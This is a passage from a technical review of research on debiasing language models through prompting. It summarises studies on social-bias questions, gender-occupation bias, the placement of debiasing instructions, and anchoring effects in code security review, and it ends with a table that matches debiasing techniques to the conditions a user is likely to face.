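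An instruction about expected outcomes is especially likely to change answers to questions about investments and delayed rewards, so a general shift in answers would produce the same pattern as disturbed heuristics. To tell the two apart, a tester would need a control with the instruction but no cue, and an outside standard, such as which option has the higher expected return.

### Social bias as a comparison

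Prompting has worked much better on social bias than on anchoring. Xu and colleagues compared four prompting methods with methods that change the model's weights. The table shows results for the six models they could train, on the short ambiguous questions where self-help did well. The averages are recalculated from the individual results.

| Method | Unbiased answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Original prompt | 54.8 |
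| Warning | 63.9 |
| Reflection | 79.0 |
| Self-help | 84.0 |
| Chain of thought | 85.5 |
| Training on anti-stereotypical replies | 51.4 |
| Training to prefer anti-stereotypical to stereotypical replies | 58.0 |
| Subtracting the weight changes of a deliberately biased copy | 71.3 |

A fourth training method, human feedback on safety, lowered the average for four of these models from 58.0% to 44.2%. Chain of thought also did best on the five-turn dialogues, reaching 96.5% across all seven models, compared with 92.3% for the warning and 90.5% for reflection. The chain-of-thought prompt asked the model to think step by step in order to avoid bias, so it was more than a plain request for reasoning.

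The scoring helps explain why the gains are so large. A typical question describes a jogger and a wheelchair user, asks which is productive, and tells the model to choose one. Declining to choose and choosing the wheelchair user both count as unbiased, so a model that chose between the two people at random would score 50%. With the original prompt, six of the seven models scored between 44% and 54%. A method can raise the score by leading the model to decline, or by making it favour the anti-stereotypical person, which would be overcorrection.

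The test also suits prompting better than training. The training examples taught models to continue sentences in anti-stereotypical ways, not to identify questions that have no answer. Prompting a model to reason gives it a chance to identify them.

Ambiguous questions about groups have a safe answer that a model can find by reasoning, but anchoring questions usually do not. For example, someone who asks what a car is worth needs a figure, so a model has to give one even if it detects the anchor.

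Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, reached a less favourable conclusion about prompting. None of the debiasing prompts they tried consistently reduced the carry-over of a model's existing bias into its prompted answers across models, tasks and groups. They used sentences that contain two occupations and a pronoun, and measured how much more often a model linked each occupation to "he" than to "she", first from the probabilities it assigned when continuing the sentence and then from its answers to multiple-choice questions. Across 40 occupations, the two sets of scores had a correlation of at least 0.94 in all four models. With chain-of-thought prompting it was at least 0.97.

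A high correlation means that the same occupations remain the most biased, but the bias itself may have shrunk. If a prompt halved the bias for every occupation, the correlation would still be exactly 1. In Llama 3 70B, the average size of the bias fell by about half, from 22.0 to 11.2 points, when three worked examples preceded the questions.

Where the bias decreased depended on whether the sentence made clear which occupation the pronoun referred to. Half the sentences did, and in the other half the pronoun could refer to either occupation. The table gives the average size of the bias in percentage points.

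| Model | Ambiguous: continuation | Ambiguous: question | Clear: continuation | Clear: question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 46.0 | 45.9 | 27.7 | 5.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 38.4 | 19.6 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| Falcon 40B | 39.7 | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 45.7 | 45.5 | 22.4 | 12.8 |

Asking a direct question reduced the bias in all four models when the sentence determined the answer, but only in the largest model when it didn't. The unanswerable questions had no "cannot be determined" option, at least in the published example, so the models could rely only on their associations. The contrast resembles the one between known and invented quantities in Bose's anchoring experiment.

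### Where to put the instruction

An instruction can come before the question, after it or in the system prompt. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared these three placements on small models from 2024. They used moral dilemmas, court cases, medical triage decisions and conflicts between social roles, each with two options, and retold each case to bring out a different value, to stress short-term or long-term consequences, or to make one option more vivid. The instruction asked the model in general terms to decide by its values. This table gives the percentage of cases in which the retelling changed the model's choice.

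| Position of the instruction | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 28.6 | 21.9 | 32.3 |
| Before the question | 29.0 | 24.0 | 26.9 |
| After the question | 29.6 | 23.9 | 29.3 |
| System prompt | 20.8 | 21.0 | 22.0 |

Putting the instruction in the system prompt worked best in all three models, but the benefit ranged from 10.3 points for Qwen to 0.9 for Mistral. Moving the instruction from before the question to after it made little difference, even though only an earlier instruction can change how the model processes the cue.

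Hwang and colleagues also sampled each answer repeatedly to estimate how far the probabilities of the two options had moved. A drop in flips with only a slight movement accounted for 7.0 of the 7.8 points of improvement in Llama and 8.7 of the 10.3 points in Qwen. Flips with a large movement fell by only 0.7 and 1.6 points, respectively. The system prompt therefore seems to have made close decisions more stable more than it weakened the influence of strong framing.

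Some of the flips had causes other than framing. Paraphrasing cases without changing their framing altered between 11% and 23% of choices on average, depending on the model and the kind of retelling the paraphrases were a baseline for. Making an option more vivid had no larger effect than paraphrasing, so there was probably little bias for an instruction to remove. Other retellings changed the decision itself. For example, one original option was to spend money on a community's immediate needs, but the long-term version made this a long-term allocation for its "enduring needs", which is a good reason for a different choice.

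Two other prompts appeared to make framing effects much worse. Telling the models to be objective raised the flip rate to between 51% and 53% in all three, and chain of thought raised it to 58% in Qwen. Hwang and colleagues conclude that such prompts amplify sensitivity to framing. However, two unrelated answers to a question with two evenly matched options disagree half the time, so flip rates near 50% may instead mean that the models' answers had become unrelated to each other. The rates under the objectivity instruction were close to 50% for every kind of retelling, even vividness, where Mistral had started at 9%.

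The prompts may simply have changed the models' answers in general. Hwang and colleagues report that the prompts also shifted answers to the original cases. If the new answers were compared with those given before the instruction, as in *CogBias*, this shift alone could account for many of the flips.

Their own method, which combines a system prompt with changes to the model's activations, reduced the flip rate to 13.2% for Llama, 18.2% for Mistral and 21.1% for Qwen. Compared with a line in the system prompt alone, it helped Llama a good deal but Qwen hardly at all.

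### Models that move in opposite directions

Bias warnings are based on the assumption that a model follows the biasing cue, but some models move away from it. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked eight models whether pieces of code contained a security flaw. They changed only one sentence before the code. In the anchoring test, that sentence gave the result of an earlier check. The explicit version labelled the code "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE", while the milder version stated whether the code had passed its security checks.

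The table shows results for 435 flawed samples of C and C++ code. Each figure is the percentage of flaws the model flagged after a bad result minus the percentage it flagged after a good one. A positive figure means the model followed the anchor.

| Model | Explicit verdict | Passed or did not pass |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | +40.9 | +20.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +28.1 | +10.1 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | +27.7 | +9.7 |
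| DeepSeek V3.1 | +25.4 | +16.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +9.2 | +9.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +4.3 | +7.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | −9.3 | −0.5 |
| Mistral Small 3 | −9.4 | +21.6 |

GPT-5.2 flagged *fewer* flaws when the prompt called the code vulnerable, and the milder wording had no significant effect on it. Mistral's answers shifted away from the explicit verdict but toward the milder one. Both patterns also appeared in Java and Python code, so they are unlikely to be artifacts of one set of samples.

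Telling a model to lean away from earlier verdicts would help Claude but make GPT-5.2 worse. For Mistral, the right correction would depend on how the earlier result was worded. Deleting the earlier result works in every case because it doesn't require knowing which way the model would have moved. Telling the model to ignore it is less dependable. Shahriar and colleagues report that standard prompt-based defences, including requests to ignore everything except the code, failed against deliberately misleading information about the code.

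Averages can hide such movements within a single model. Claude's detection rate differed by less than a point when the prompt credited the code to a senior security engineer rather than a new junior developer. But Claude caught 12 flaws only when the code was credited to the junior developer, and 15 others only when it was credited to the senior engineer.

The cues changed how readily the models flagged code but not how well they distinguished flawed code from sound code. Across all models and cues, false alarms rose by almost exactly as much as correct detections. Shahriar and colleagues take this as a sign of bias, arguing that a closer look at sound code should not turn up flaws. That isn't conclusive, because a reviewer who reasonably trusts an earlier warning would also flag more code of both kinds. The models' explanations are better evidence. GPT-5.2 flagged nine pieces of flawed code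 only when they supposedly came from the senior engineer, but it identified the actual problem in just two.

The effect of anchors also depended on the type of flaw. Anchors moved detection by an average of 10.5 points for flaws with a recognisable form, such as writing past the end of a block of memory, and by 16.8 points for flaws that require the model to follow values through the program. Without a cue, the models had found the recognisable flaws more often, so their answers on those flaws may have been harder to shift. Part of the difference could also be a ceiling effect, since a detection rate that starts near 100% has little room to rise.

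Stronger models are not always easier to debias with instructions. In the paper-recommendation test, the mild instruction to ignore prestige reduced flips among the open-weight models but increased them among the three frontier models. A prompt that worked on one model is therefore worth testing again after an upgrade. The task can matter too. Wang and colleagues suggest that reflection suits factual questions and targeted prompts suit preferences, but their results only partly support this.

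### Choosing a technique

The next table matches techniques to the conditions a user is likely to face. "Strong" means the technique works by design or well-controlled tests agree that it does. "Moderate" means good results with a notable gap in the evidence, such as a missing control or tests on only older models. "Weak" means small, mixed or isolated results. More than one row can apply to the same question.

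| Condition | Case | Technique the evidence favours | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of cue | Order of two options | Ask in both orders and combine the answers | Strong for cancelling position bias, though many results may become ties |
| | The user's opinion | Turn it into a neutral question and send that in a fresh call | Moderate: the main test measured agreement and tone, not accuracy |
| | Framing of the whole question | Have a separate call rewrite it neutrally, then check that the facts survived | Moderate for GPT-4, weak for other models |
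| | Group membership, where the facts don't settle the question | Ask for reasoning and allow "cannot be determined" | Moderate: few tests check whether models then decline answerable questions |
| Can the cue be removed? | Yes, and its place is known | Delete it with software, or use a blinded copy | Strong, if the rest of the prompt doesn't reveal it |
| | Yes, but nobody has located it | Check and rewrite the prompt sentence by sentence, in several rounds | Moderate: older models, and no accuracy figures without cues |
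| | No, but it is a separate item | Name it in an ignore instruction and state the criteria | Moderate for labels, weak for scores |
| | No, and it runs through the text, like writing style | No prompt has clear support | – |
| Does the model know the answer? | Yes | Usually none, because irrelevant anchors have little effect | Moderate |
| | Partly | Have it set criteria that don't depend on the anchor, or give it another sound number to reason from | Weak |
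| | No | Find better information, since the model has nothing else to fall back on | Moderate |
| Form of answer | A choice or a verdict | Ask the model to check its verdict for one named bias | Moderate: tests included the cue but rarely a control without it |
| | An estimate or a score | Remove the cue; if that is impossible, have the model restate the figures | Strong for removal, weak for restating |
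| | A quantity the model can calculate from the prompt | Ask for the written arithmetic before the answer | Moderate: one preregistered comparison on four models |
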